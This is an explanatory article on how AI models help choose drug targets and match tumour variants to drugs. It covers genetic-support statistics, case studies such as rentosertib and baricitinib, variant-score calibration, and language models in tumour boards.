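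A knowledge graph is a network of claims, such as "protein A activates protein B" or "drug C blocks protein A", that software collects from databases and published papers. A model can rank proteins by how many paths in the graph connect them to a disease. This helps researchers find mechanisms that no single paper describes, but a path can include a weak or mistaken claim.

Gene-expression models identify genes that are more or less active in diseased tissue than in healthy tissue. But a gene in a scarred lung may be more active because the lung is repairing itself, and blocking it would then make the patient worse.

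Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, and chemists search that shape for a pocket that a drug could fit. A deep pocket is not evidence that the protein is involved in the disease. The prediction can also miss a pocket that opens only when the protein moves.

Language-model systems propose a target and give an argument for it. In 2025 Google described its AI co-scientist, which uses several copies of a language model to generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. Such a system can address every property of a good target in one fluent paragraph, but it draws mostly on published work, and its argument may not describe what produced the ranking.

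| Method | Causes the disease? | Can a drug reach it? | Is acting on it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic scores | Strongest evidence, if the gene is the right one | No | Partly, from the gene's links to other diseases |
| Knowledge graphs | Suggestive | Yes, if a known drug already acts on it | Only harms that somebody has reported |
| Gene-expression models | Weak, since a change may be a result of the disease | No | Partly, from which healthy tissues use the gene |
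| Predicted structures | No | Yes, as a first estimate | Partly, if similar proteins share the pocket |
| Language-model systems | As good as the papers behind the argument | As good as the papers | As good as the papers |

### From 100 candidates to seven

In this invented example, 5,000 genes are plausible candidates for a disease, and 100 of them (2%) are valid targets. A model enriches its top ranks fivefold, so 10% of its top 100 genes are valid targets. The team tests these top 100 genes in an assay, a laboratory test that measures, for example, whether switching off a gene reduces scarring in cells. The assay has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it passes 8 of the 10 valid targets and 9 of the 90 false ones. A second assay then tests the 17 genes that passed. It has the same sensitivity and specificity, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

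| | Valid | False | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After one assay | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| After a second, independent assay | 6.4 | 0.9 | 88% |
| After two assays that share the model's bias | 6.4 | 30.6 | 17% |

The model alone would be a very poor basis for choosing a target, since on average nine of its top ten picks would be wrong. But it saves a lot of work. To find 6.4 valid targets among randomly chosen genes, the team would need to run 500 genes through the first assay and 57 through the second, and about five false targets would pass both.

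A low rank, however, is almost no evidence against a gene. Ninety of the 100 valid targets are outside the top 100, where they make up 1.8% of the genes, barely less than the 2% in the full list. A scientist with a good reason to study the gene in 900th place shouldn't drop it because of the ranking.

The last row of the table shows what happens when the assays aren't independent of the model. Suppose the model learned mainly from one line of laboratory-grown cells, and 30 of the 90 false candidates are on the list only because of a peculiarity of those cells. If both assays use the same cells, all 30 pass both times. The other 60 false candidates fail at the usual rate, and 0.6 of them pass both assays. The share of valid targets is 18% after the first assay and 17% after the second, so the second assay doesn't raise it, even though each assay would look 90% specific when tested on ordinary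 genes.

If 44 candidates pass the first assay when a team expected 17, the model may be much better than the team thought, or the assay may be responding to a peculiarity the candidates share that has nothing to do with the disease. To distinguish between these explanations, the team can test the candidates in different cells, or run the assay on genes that share the suspected peculiarity but that nobody believes are involved in the disease. If those genes also pass, the assay is measuring the wrong thing.

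### Validating a target

Target validation usually begins with human genetic evidence that the model didn't use. If the model ranked a gene first because of data from a British biobank, the check has to come from a different dataset, such as a biobank in Japan or Mexico. A statistical geneticist also needs to know the direction of the gene's effect. People who inherit a broken copy of the gene PCSK9 have low cholesterol and less heart disease, which was a good reason to develop drugs that block the protein. If the broken copy had made them ill, blocking the protein would have been dangerous.

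Next, cell biologists switch the target's gene off, or turn it up, in relevant cells and watch what happens. For lung scarring, the relevant cells are those that lay down scar tissue, preferably from patients. The biologists should also block the protein with a chemical, because a drug rarely removes a protein as completely as gene editing does. If the two methods disagree, one of them may be affecting something other than the target.

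The team then repeats the test in a second model system, such as an animal or a cluster of human cells that mimics an organ. *TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway* describes such a test of TNIK, a protein that an AI system had picked as a target for lung scarring. The researchers gave mice a different TNIK blocker from the one the AI's developers had made, and scarred their lungs with radiation. The blocker significantly reduced the scarring. This makes it less likely that the original result came from a side effect of one compound, though a mouse injured by radiation is still a poor model for a person whose lungs scar for no known reason.

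Before a large trial, researchers look for a biomarker of target engagement, a measurement in patients showing that the drug has reached its target and changed the target's activity. *Inhaled LTI-03 for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2026) reports a trial of a drug that wasn't described as an AI discovery. Doctors brushed cells from deep in the airways of people who had inhaled the drug or a placebo for 14 days, and levels of two proteins related to the disease fell at both doses. With 24 participants and many measurements, some of the changes could be chance, and they are downstream effects that don't directly prove engagement. But a measurement like this makes a later failure much easier to interpret. If a drug fully engages its target and patients don't improve, the target was probably wrong. Without evidence of engagement, the problem could also be the dose or the molecule.

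Clinical trials come last. Phase I mainly tests safety, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II gives the first real indication of whether the drug works in patients, and phase III tests the drug in enough patients to support approval.

### What clinicians contribute

Clinicians can judge whether the model was given the right question, starting with how the disease was defined. Suppose a company trains a model on the records of people diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, but some are adults who actually have slow-onset type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system attacks the pancreas. The model ranks an immune gene near the top. A diabetes specialist would suspect that some patients were mislabelled, whereas a data scientist might report the gene as evidence of a new mechanism. Tsepilov and colleagues acknowledge the similar problem that patients with the same diagnosis in different studies may have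 subtly different diseases.

The choice of target also depends on how advanced the disease is in the patients who will take the drug. A target that starts a disease may be useless once the damage is done. For example, a drug that stops new scarring won't restore a lung that scarred years ago. A clinician can say at what stage patients usually reach a doctor.

Clinicians also know which outcomes patients care about. A drug can lower a protein in the blood without helping patients breathe more easily. For lung scarring, trials usually measure forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, because its decline predicts death reasonably well. If a team can measure only an outcome that patients wouldn't notice, a clinician should say so before the company pays for a trial.

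### How much genetic support is worth

The best evidence on any ranking method comes from genetics. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 pairs of drug target and disease from a commercial database against 81,939 links between genes and traits. They counted a pair as having genetic support if the gene had a link to the same disease or a very similar one. Their main measure, relative success, is:

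relative success = (share of supported programmes that succeed) / (share of unsupported programmes that succeed)

Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from phase I to approval. About 10% of all drugs that enter trials win approval, and about 7% of the pairs that reached trials had genetic support. On those figures, roughly 23% of supported programmes would succeed, compared with 9% of the others. Genetic support is therefore well worth having, but more than three-quarters of the programmes that have it would still fail.

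The ratio was 3.7 for diseases caused by a fault in a single gene. It was also higher when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene. The size of the variant's effect on disease risk made no clear difference, which makes sense because a drug can act on a protein far more strongly than a common variant does.

Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced the result almost exactly, with a ratio of 2.63. When they replaced the commercial database with a pool of open trial registries and used open genetic data, the ratio fell to 1.52, mainly because the registries' lists of diseases were broad and imprecise. Pooling also raised the overall success rate from 14% to 36%, and a ratio can't go much above 2.8 when 36% of the comparison group succeeds. A single curated open source gave 2.92, so the original finding holds up, but anyone who quotes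 the number should say which records it came from. Kostiuk and colleagues work for the drug-discovery company Gero and have made their software and data public.

These ratios don't measure how likely a gene near the top of a genetic ranking is to become a drug target, which Minikel and colleagues examined for type 2 diabetes. Of 19 genes that cause inherited forms of diabetes, 4 were targets of approved drugs. Of the 217 genes that association studies had found before 2020, only one other gene was a target (about 0.5%), as were 0.3% of the 645 genes that newer studies added. Some of the rest may become targets later, since programmes that started from genetics took an average of 13 years to reach a first trial. But a team that picked at random from such a list would almost always pick a gene that no approved drug targets.

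Tsepilov and colleagues tried to improve the odds of success by combining evidence about efficacy and safety. Targets of trials that stopped for safety reasons tended to be linked to more diseases than other genes were. Targets did best when a variant altered the protein itself and the gene was linked to between two and five broad areas of disease. This group had a relative success of 4.8 and included 52 of the 242 approved pairs with genetic support. The study is a preprint, and Tsepilov and colleagues appear to have chosen these limits after seeing which targets had succeeded, so the advantage will probably be smaller for new drugs.

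### A chosen target and a designed molecule

News reports about "AI-discovered drugs" often fail to distinguish between using a model to choose the target and using one to design the molecule that acts on it. A model may have done either or both. Success in designing a molecule doesn't show that a model can choose targets.

| Drug | Source of the target | Source of the molecule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
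| Rentosertib | AI ranking, with filters that researchers set | Generative AI | Promising small trial, phase III under way |
| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | Knowledge graph, steered by experts | An existing arthritis drug | Fewer deaths in large trials |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI's platform and scientists | New molecule from the same company | Safe, but no better than placebo |
| Zasocitinib | Already the target of an approved drug | Computer-aided design | Success in phase III |

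Takeda reported in December 2025 that its psoriasis drug zasocitinib had succeeded in phase III. The drug's target, TYK2, has good genetic support, and another company's TYK2 inhibitor had been on the market since 2022, so the result is evidence only for the drug's chemistry.

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the most advanced drug for which AI was used both to help find the target and to design the molecule. It is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease in which the lungs scar for no known reason. According to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, the company's PandaOmics software combined patients' molecular data with information from papers and trial reports. Researchers then filtered for types of protein that small molecules can block and for targets new enough to patent. They chose TNIK from the resulting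 shortlist, and a separate program, Chemistry42, generated the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that the team took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, which then went through animal tests and a safety trial in 78 healthy people.

The phase IIa trial, published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, randomly assigned 71 Chinese patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of forced vital capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. That would be remarkable if it held up, because existing drugs only slow the decline. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the standards for lung testing treat two breaths by the same person as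 consistent if they differ by up to 150 millilitres. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2026) reports that blood markers of scarring also fell, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation. Side effects included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* calls them rare). AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the investigators asked for longer trials in a more varied, international group of patients.

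The phase III trial is longer but again runs only in China. It will follow 320 patients at 47 centres for 52 weeks and compare how fast their vital capacity declines. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the trial in July, and the first patient received the drug in September. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, told Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would take three to four years if all goes well. He also said that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. Researchers had already studied the protein in cancer, though, so it wasn't entirely unknown when the software identified it. An inhaled version has clearance for its first safety trial, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026).

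**Baricitinib.** In early 2020 BenevolentAI, a London company, searched for an approved drug that might treat COVID-19. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company's staff added about 40,000 links from recent coronavirus papers to its knowledge graph. They extracted 556 human proteins associated with the virus, mapped how these interact, and revised the map three times as they learned more. They then looked for a drug that would both calm the immune system and hinder the virus. Baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, seemed able to do both. So people guided the search at every stage, and the model never produced a single ranked list for them to accept or reject.

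Laboratory tests then confirmed that baricitinib acts on the proteins that the antiviral theory required (*Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, 2026). In three early randomized trials with 2,659 patients, those who got baricitinib had a 36% lower risk of dying within 28 days, with an uncertainty range of 20% to 49% (*The Efficacy and Safety of Janus Kinase Inhibitors for Patients With COVID-19*). The largest trial found a smaller benefit. Of 4,148 patients on baricitinib, 514 died (12.4%), compared with 546 of 4,008 on usual care alone (13.6%), or about one fewer death for every 80 patients (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2022, *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*). The usually quoted 13% reduction is adjusted for the patients' ages. *Antivirals in COVID-19* notes that some other trials found no clear benefit.

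Baricitinib is the best example of a computer-assisted prediction that saved lives, but one example is weak evidence of how often such predictions succeed. The trials also can't separate the drug's predicted antiviral effect from its anti-inflammatory effect, which doctors already knew about. Smith and colleagues mention another group that used a knowledge graph to propose 41 approved drugs for COVID-19. Of these, steroids helped, hydroxychloroquine generally didn't, and as far as Smith and colleagues knew in 2021, nobody had tested the rest in randomized trials.

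**BEN-2293.** The same company had much less success with eczema. BenevolentAI developed BEN-2293 as a cream that blocks three related receptors, TrkA, TrkB and TrkC, hoping to relieve both itch and inflammation. An early trial showed what the company called a trend towards a meaningful effect. Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI, cruel R&D* reports that in the next trial, 91 adults applied the cream or a placebo for 28 days. The cream was safe but worked no better than the placebo. Safety was the primary endpoint, so BenevolentAI (2023) could truthfully say that the trial met its main goal. Its chief scientific officer, Anne Phelan, told pharmaphorum (*BenevolentAI lead atopic dermatitis drug misses the mark*) that the efficacy results were "not conclusive" and that one measure of eczema severity still supported the idea. That is possible, but a company with only one drug in efficacy trials has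 a strong incentive to see it that way. Rentosertib's promising result comes from a trial of similar size, so it too may not hold up in the next one.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) reports that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase I, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase II the figure was about 40%, close to the usual rate, though only about ten drugs had got that far. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while phase II is the first serious test of the target. These early figures therefore fit the view that AI has improved molecules more than it has improved the choice of targets, but they cover far too few drugs to prove it.

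### Rankings that favour famous genes

Scientists study some genes far more than others, and a model that learns from papers can rank a gene highly just because it is well studied. Suppose 2,000 papers mention gene A, and 20 of them (1%) also mention a certain disease. Only 20 papers mention gene B, but 10 of them (50%) also mention the disease. A model that counts the papers mentioning both gene and disease ranks A first, although B's connection to the disease is much more specific.

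The baricitinib search shows the problem in practice. Smith and colleagues first ranked human proteins by their number of links to the virus. ACE2, the protein the virus uses to enter cells, came first with 6,413 links, which was correct but already well known. CDSN, a protein that helps hold the outer layer of skin together, came second with 3,873. The most likely explanation is that CDSN was confused with the coronavirus's spike, because both are called "S protein". The error did no harm because experts went on to examine the mechanisms, but a company that invested equally in the top two targets without that check would have wasted half its money.

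One correction is to measure how much more often a gene and a disease appear together than they would by chance, given how often each appears. BenevolentAI's literature search used such a measure alongside the raw count. The correction would put gene B ahead of gene A, but it can't help with a gene that nobody has written about. Genetic studies are better here because they scan the whole genome, whether or not anyone finds a gene interesting.

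A team can compare its model with a crude baseline that ranks genes by how many papers mention them. If the model is barely better than that baseline at finding known targets, its ranking mostly reflects how much each gene has been studied.

### Tests that leak the answer

Developers often test a ranking model by checking whether it puts the targets of approved drugs near the top. Passing this test is much easier than identifying those targets in advance. Once a drug succeeds, hundreds of papers describe its target's role in the disease, and a model trained on those papers can rank the target highly by reproducing what they report.

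Genetic evidence for a target can also appear only after the drugs have been developed. The GLP-1 receptor is the target of some of the most successful drugs for diabetes and obesity, the first of which reached the market in 2005. Tsepilov and colleagues found genetic support for it only in data from the Million Veteran Program, which didn't begin recruiting until 2011. They count the receptor as a success for genetics, but this evidence could not have guided the developers of the first drugs.

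Minikel and colleagues found that most genetic support was of this kind and appeared after the drug programme had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore says it is unclear how much it would help a company to use genetic support to choose its targets from the start. It would probably help a good deal for single-gene diseases, because King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that such support also predicted later successes. The case for using common variants is weaker.

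The locus-to-gene model has a subtler leak. Its training examples of correctly identified genes included targets from advanced clinical trials, so a drug's progress may have helped raise its target's score, and that score is then used as evidence that high scores predict progress. The effect is probably small, because Kostiuk and colleagues got similar ratios with three other definitions of genetic support (2.57 to 2.94, against 2.76 for locus-to-gene), though some of their data also came from Open Targets.

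The proper test is to rank the targets using only data up to a set date, such as the end of 2015, and count how many of the top ones succeeded afterwards. Insilico used a cutoff like this in part of PandaOmics's training. Such a cutoff is very hard to impose on a language model, because its developers can't easily remove everything published after 2015 from what it has learned. The only convincing test of a language model is to record its predictions now and wait years to see which succeed. A laboratory can get a partial answer sooner by running the model's top 50 genes and 50 randomly chosen ones through the same assay, with the samples labelled so that nobody doing the work knows which group they belong to.

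### What the FDA and EMA cover

Regulators have said little about using AI to choose a drug target. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI that produces evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made, and explicitly excludes drug discovery. For the uses it covers, the FDA asks companies to define the question the model is meant to answer, judge the risk of a wrong answer, and show that the model is credible for that use. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) does mention discovery in a 2024 reflection paper, but treats it as low-risk for regulators because a model that performs badly there mainly harms the company that relied on it. In January 2026 the two agencies published ten shared principles for AI in drug development, but these are broad and don't set a standard for ranking targets.

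This is a defensible place to draw the line, because a company needs permission to give a new drug to people and must support its application with laboratory and animal data, whether or not a model chose the target. The gap is in what patients hear when they consider joining a trial. They may take "AI discovered this target" as a reason for confidence, so the doctor who explains the trial should describe the human and laboratory evidence instead.

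The exemption also ends if the company uses the model's output as evidence. The EMA paper says that when results from discovery contribute to the case for approval, the company should follow the same principles as for other preclinical work. For example, if it cites a ranking to explain why the drug should work only in patients with a certain variant, it should expect to show what data the model used and how well the model performed.

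## Matching a patient's molecular findings to a drug target

A patient with advanced cancer can't wait years for a new target, so his doctor needs to know whether an existing drug acts on something found in the DNA of his tumour or the DNA he inherited. Sequencing usually turns up many variants (differences from the standard DNA sequence), and most of them do nothing. A variant justifies a drug only if it is really there, changes how the gene works, and makes this type of cancer respond to the drug. Models now make predictions about all three.

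### The board and its evidence tiers

Many hospitals send such cases to a molecular tumour board. *Molecular Tumour Board (MTB)* describes one in Ancona, Italy, where oncologists, molecular biologists, geneticists and other specialists advise on patients whose cancer resists standard treatment. Physicians refer cases through a telemedicine platform, a laboratory runs one of four sequencing tests, and the whole board evaluates the mutations. A board doesn't always recommend a drug. According to *Transitioning the Molecular Tumor Board from Proof of Concept to Clinical Routine*, the Freiburg board, which took on 488 patients between 2015 and 2018, also recommended further tests. The board found its approach effective for a "small but relevant proportion" of patients.

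Boards grade each match between a variant and a drug by the evidence supporting it. Two common scales are ESCAT, from the European Society for Medical Oncology, and OncoKB, from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. They correspond roughly as follows.

| Evidence for the match | ESCAT | OncoKB |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is established for this variant in this cancer | Tier I | Level 1 or 2 |
| Patients with this cancer have responded, but the size of the benefit is unclear | Tier II | Level 3A |
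| The drug works for this variant in another cancer | Tier III | Level 3B |
| Only laboratory or computer evidence | Tier IV | Level 4 |

The scales treat evidence from the patient's type of cancer separately from evidence in other cancers, because the same variant can behave differently in each. Vemurafenib, which blocks the protein BRAF, shrinks about half of melanomas with the BRAF mutation V600E. Given alone for bowel cancers with the same mutation, it shrank about one in 20, because those tumours bypass the blocked protein through another one, EGFR. ESCAT places a match based only on a computer prediction in the lower half of Tier IV.

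### How far a prediction may count

Before a board can grade a match, it has to know whether the variant is harmful. Suppose a woman with ovarian cancer has inherited a missense variant in the gene BRCA2, which swaps one building block of the protein for another. Misjudging the variant could harm both her and her healthy sister. If it breaks the gene, a type of drug called a PARP inhibitor is more likely to work for her, and her sister may consider having her own ovaries removed.

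Laboratories classify inherited variants under a 2015 standard from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. The standard has 28 criteria and five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* (Laner, 2026) sets out the arithmetic that researchers later fitted to the standard. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio and a number of points. The calculation applies Bayes' rule to a variant that starts with a 10% chance of being harmful.

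| Strength of evidence | Points | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm with this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 19% |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 32% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 68% |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 97% |

A variant is classed as "likely pathogenic" at a 90% probability of being harmful (6 points) and "pathogenic" at 99% (10 points). If software gives the BRCA2 variant a score that counts as strong evidence, the odds that it is harmful rise from 1:9 to 18.7:9, a probability of about 68%. That makes the variant worth testing, but it stays in the uncertain class, which covers 0 to 5 points. If a laboratory test then shows that the altered protein repairs DNA badly, and this counts as moderate evidence, the odds rise to 81:9 and the probability to 90%, so the variant is reclassified as likely pathogenic.

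The 2015 standard was stricter still, counting software predictions only as supporting evidence, and only if all the tools a laboratory used agreed. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, assessed how strong the evidence from the tools' scores was. They took 11,834 missense variants that laboratories had already classified, excluding those known to be in the tools' training data. For each possible score, they examined the variants with the closest scores and estimated what share were harmful. They accepted a threshold only if every score beyond it met the required strength of evidence, even at the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range. They then checked the thresholds on 9,114 newer variants.

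Several of the 13 tools reached "strong" for harm, but none reached "very strong". REVEL, one of the best, combines other tools' scores into a number between 0 and 1. *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to newer tools, including Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense.

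| Lowest score that counts as evidence of harm | REVEL | AlphaMissense |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.644 | 0.792 |
| Moderate | 0.773 | 0.906 |
| Strong | 0.932 | 0.990 |

AlphaMissense's developers recommended a cut-off of 0.564, but by this calibration a score at that level is no evidence either way. They also labelled 32% of all missense variants "likely pathogenic", a term that requires much stronger evidence in a clinical report. An older tool, CADD, did worse, because a score at its usual cut-off of 20 was moderate evidence that a variant was harmless. A doctor who reads "damaging" or "likely pathogenic" in a software report should therefore ask for the score and look up what evidence it provides.

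The starting probability matters too. Pejaver and colleagues estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are harmful, whereas the 10% figure comes from experience with patients sent for testing. Using the lower figure, they required a likelihood ratio of 33.5 for strong evidence, which raises the probability that a variant is harmful to 61%. With either starting probability, a prediction that just qualifies as strong evidence leaves that probability well below 90%.

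Two of their rules prevent laboratories from overstating the evidence. A laboratory must choose its tool before seeing any scores, because if it tried several, it would usually get an alarming score from at least one and could report only that score. It also can't give more than 4 points in total for a high score and the variant's position in an important part of the protein, because that could count the same evidence twice.

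Strong scores are routine. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* examined 300 research participants with rare diseases and found a median of one variant with a strong score per person, ranging from zero to four. These variants made up about 1% of each person's rare missense variants in disease genes, so the software shortens the list a great deal. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, a newer paper, may shorten it further by setting separate thresholds for individual genes instead of one for the whole genome.

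### A draft standard that gives predictions more weight

The limit on predictions may soon loosen again. The two professional bodies are preparing version 4.0 of the standard with the College of American Pathologists and ClinGen, a consortium that defines which genes and variants matter in medicine. The new version uses points throughout. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile* shows how it adds up related evidence and caps the total at each level, which should reduce double counting. *ACMG V4 Draft Preview* (2025), an account of a ClinGen workshop by the software company Zifo, notes that the old rules required at least two pieces of evidence for "likely pathogenic", while one can be enough under the draft.

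A pilot suggests that predictive data alone could be enough to classify a variant as likely pathogenic. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues asked expert laboratories to classify 30 variants under the draft standards. One missense variant, which came with only predictive data, earned 8 points, and all 25 classifications were "likely pathogenic". Only 8% of the reviewers disagreed with that result.

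This is the best evidence against the view that a prediction should only narrow the choice. But Biesecker and colleagues don't list what counted as predictive data, so the 8 points may not have come from a single software score. Reviewers were also less comfortable with a prediction that a variant was benign, and 42% disagreed when another missense variant reached "likely benign" on one point of predictive evidence.

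For now, the draft changes nothing for patients. ClinGen warns that its calculator for version 4.0 is for piloting, not clinical use, so laboratories should keep to the 2015 standard with its later updates. Even if the final version lets a prediction settle that a variant is harmful, someone must still decide whether the variant explains a particular patient's disease, which Laner points out is a separate task from classifying it, and whether a drug will help.

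### Predicting a mutation from a slide

Doctors treating lung cancer often need to know quickly whether the tumour has an EGFR mutation, because patients with one usually do best on an EGFR-blocking drug from the start. Full sequencing takes two to three weeks. A rapid test takes about two days, but it misses some mutations and uses up tissue that the sequencing needs.

Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, built EAGLE, a model that predicts EGFR mutations from the stained slides pathologists already use to diagnose lung cancer. They trained it on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering. Its AUC was 0.847 on other slides from the same centre and 0.870 on slides from elsewhere. It did better on samples from the original tumour than on samples from metastases.

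In a four-month silent trial that followed, EAGLE had an AUC of 0.890 on 197 samples from original tumours. It used two cut-offs, and only samples with scores between them would have needed the rapid test. The table compares two settings with the rapid test's earlier record at the same hospital, using full sequencing as the reference standard.

| | Rapid test for everyone | EAGLE, strictest setting | EAGLE, loosest setting |
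|---|---|---|---|
| Negative results that were right | 95.4% | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Positive results that were right | 98.8% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Rapid tests avoided | None | 18% | 43% |

The loosest setting would have avoided about 85 rapid tests without a clear loss of accuracy, since the differences between the columns are small enough to be due to chance. EAGLE's result was typically ready in 44 minutes.

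Doctors still need sequencing to choose the treatment. EAGLE can't distinguish between EGFR mutations, some of which need different drugs. The tumours it wrongly identified as EGFR-mutant had changes in related genes, such as ERBB2, MET or ROS1, which can make a tumour look like an EGFR-mutant one under the microscope. A patient with a ROS1 change who received an EGFR drug based on EAGLE's result would miss out on a ROS1 drug that could have helped.

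Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026) found a more serious weakness in an independent test of EAGLE, reported in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*. The AUC was 0.83 for 1,759 patients in Boston and 0.81 for 339 in Europe, but only 0.68 among the Boston centre's Asian patients and 0.66 for samples from the lining of the lung. Training on patients of similar ancestry was evidently not enough to make predictions reliable for Asian patients, since a rival model, DeepGEM, had been trained on Chinese patients and its AUC in the Asian group was 0.52, about the same as guessing.

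The results for Asian patients matter even more because 63% of them had an EGFR mutation, compared with 25% of the Boston patients overall. With cut-offs that avoided 57% of rapid tests, sensitivity was 84%, specificity was 99%, and 95% of patients with a negative result did not have the mutation. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a group where 63% have the mutation, that last figure would fall to 78%, and the lower AUC for Asian patients suggests it could be even lower.

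Campanella and colleagues suggest that hospitals without a rapid test could use EAGLE to start chemotherapy or immunotherapy sooner when the slide looks negative. This deserves more caution than they give it, because the model would decide the first treatment for the patients whom a missed mutation would harm, and nothing would correct the error until the sequencing results came back. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how EAGLE affects patients' outcomes.

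### Language models as advisers to the board

Studies of language models in tumour boards mostly measure how often the model agrees with the specialists, and the results depend heavily on the cases. *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models* used 25 simulated head and neck cancer cases and found that ChatGPT-4o agreed with the board on 84% of them and Llama 3 on 92%.

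Models had more difficulty with real patients. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* followed 17 cases through a working board, using two small models that ran on the hospital's own computers. Gemma-3-12b named the board's first choice of treatment in 35% of cases and gpt-oss-20b in 41%. On the simpler question of whether to aim for a cure or to relieve symptoms, Gemma agreed with the board in 94% of cases and gpt-oss in 59%. With so few patients, the true rate behind the 35% could be anywhere from 14% to 62%. Larger models might do better.

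The board in that study decided before it saw the models' advice, so the advice couldn't influence its initial plan. It then changed the plan substantially in one case, because a model's output showed that a follow-up examination was still missing. The benefit was modest, but a board can check for such a gap in seconds.

The errors tend toward overtreatment. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* found that every family of models it tested wrote too much, sometimes ordered too many next steps and tended to suggest more aggressive treatment than the board had. Where one board had recommended only radiation after surgery, the models proposed a new scan first, followed by possible further surgery or a different form of radiation. For another patient, who had no symptoms, the board thought lymphoma unlikely and planned only repeat scans, but Google's Gemma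 described a lymphoma that had resisted treatment and spread to the nervous system. A board that believed this could have given the patient toxic drugs unnecessarily.

Models also differ in how cautious they are. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* compared two and found that one agreed substantially with the specialists, while the other was more cautious and agreed less. Lower agreement doesn't make the second model worse, because the board's decision is a weak reference standard. Nobody knows how the patient would have done on a different treatment.

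Most of these cases also depended on decisions about surgery and radiation rather than on matching a drug to a mutation. For molecular tumor boards, Berman, Sundberg Malek and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, built a system that searches the medical literature and uses a language model to recommend treatments with references. Board members can work out the ESCAT tier of each suggestion by reading those references.

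Preparing the cases is a safer use. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* cites studies in which an older kind of language software gathered scattered records for prostate cancer boards and significantly cut preparation time. Mistakes in a summary still matter, but the specialists can check it against the original records.

### When a plausible match doesn't help

A patient may not benefit from a matched drug even when the sequencing is right, the variant is harmful and the drug acts on it. SHIVA, a French trial, was the first randomized test of matching drugs to molecular changes across many types of cancer. *Treatment According to Molecular Profiling in Relapsed/Refractory Cancer Patients* reports that eight centres enrolled 741 patients and randomly assigned 195 of them to either a drug matched to their tumour's molecular changes or their doctor's choice of treatment.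 Matched drugs held the cancer in check for a median of 2.3 months, compared with 2.0 months for the doctor's choice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People disagree about what went wrong in SHIVA. *Bioinformatics for precision medicine in oncology*, which describes the trial's design, says that the markers were either proven in patients or had strong laboratory support. *Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine* objects that many matches had little biological rationale, and that about 80% of patients got hormonal drugs or drugs that block a single growth pathway, PI3K. Both accounts can be true. *Exploitation of Precision Medicine Trials Data* explains that the trial used drugs outside their approved indications, so many of the matches would probably have been in Tier III or IV by ESCAT's later standard. SHIVA is therefore good evidence against acting on weak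 matches, but much weaker evidence about strong ones.

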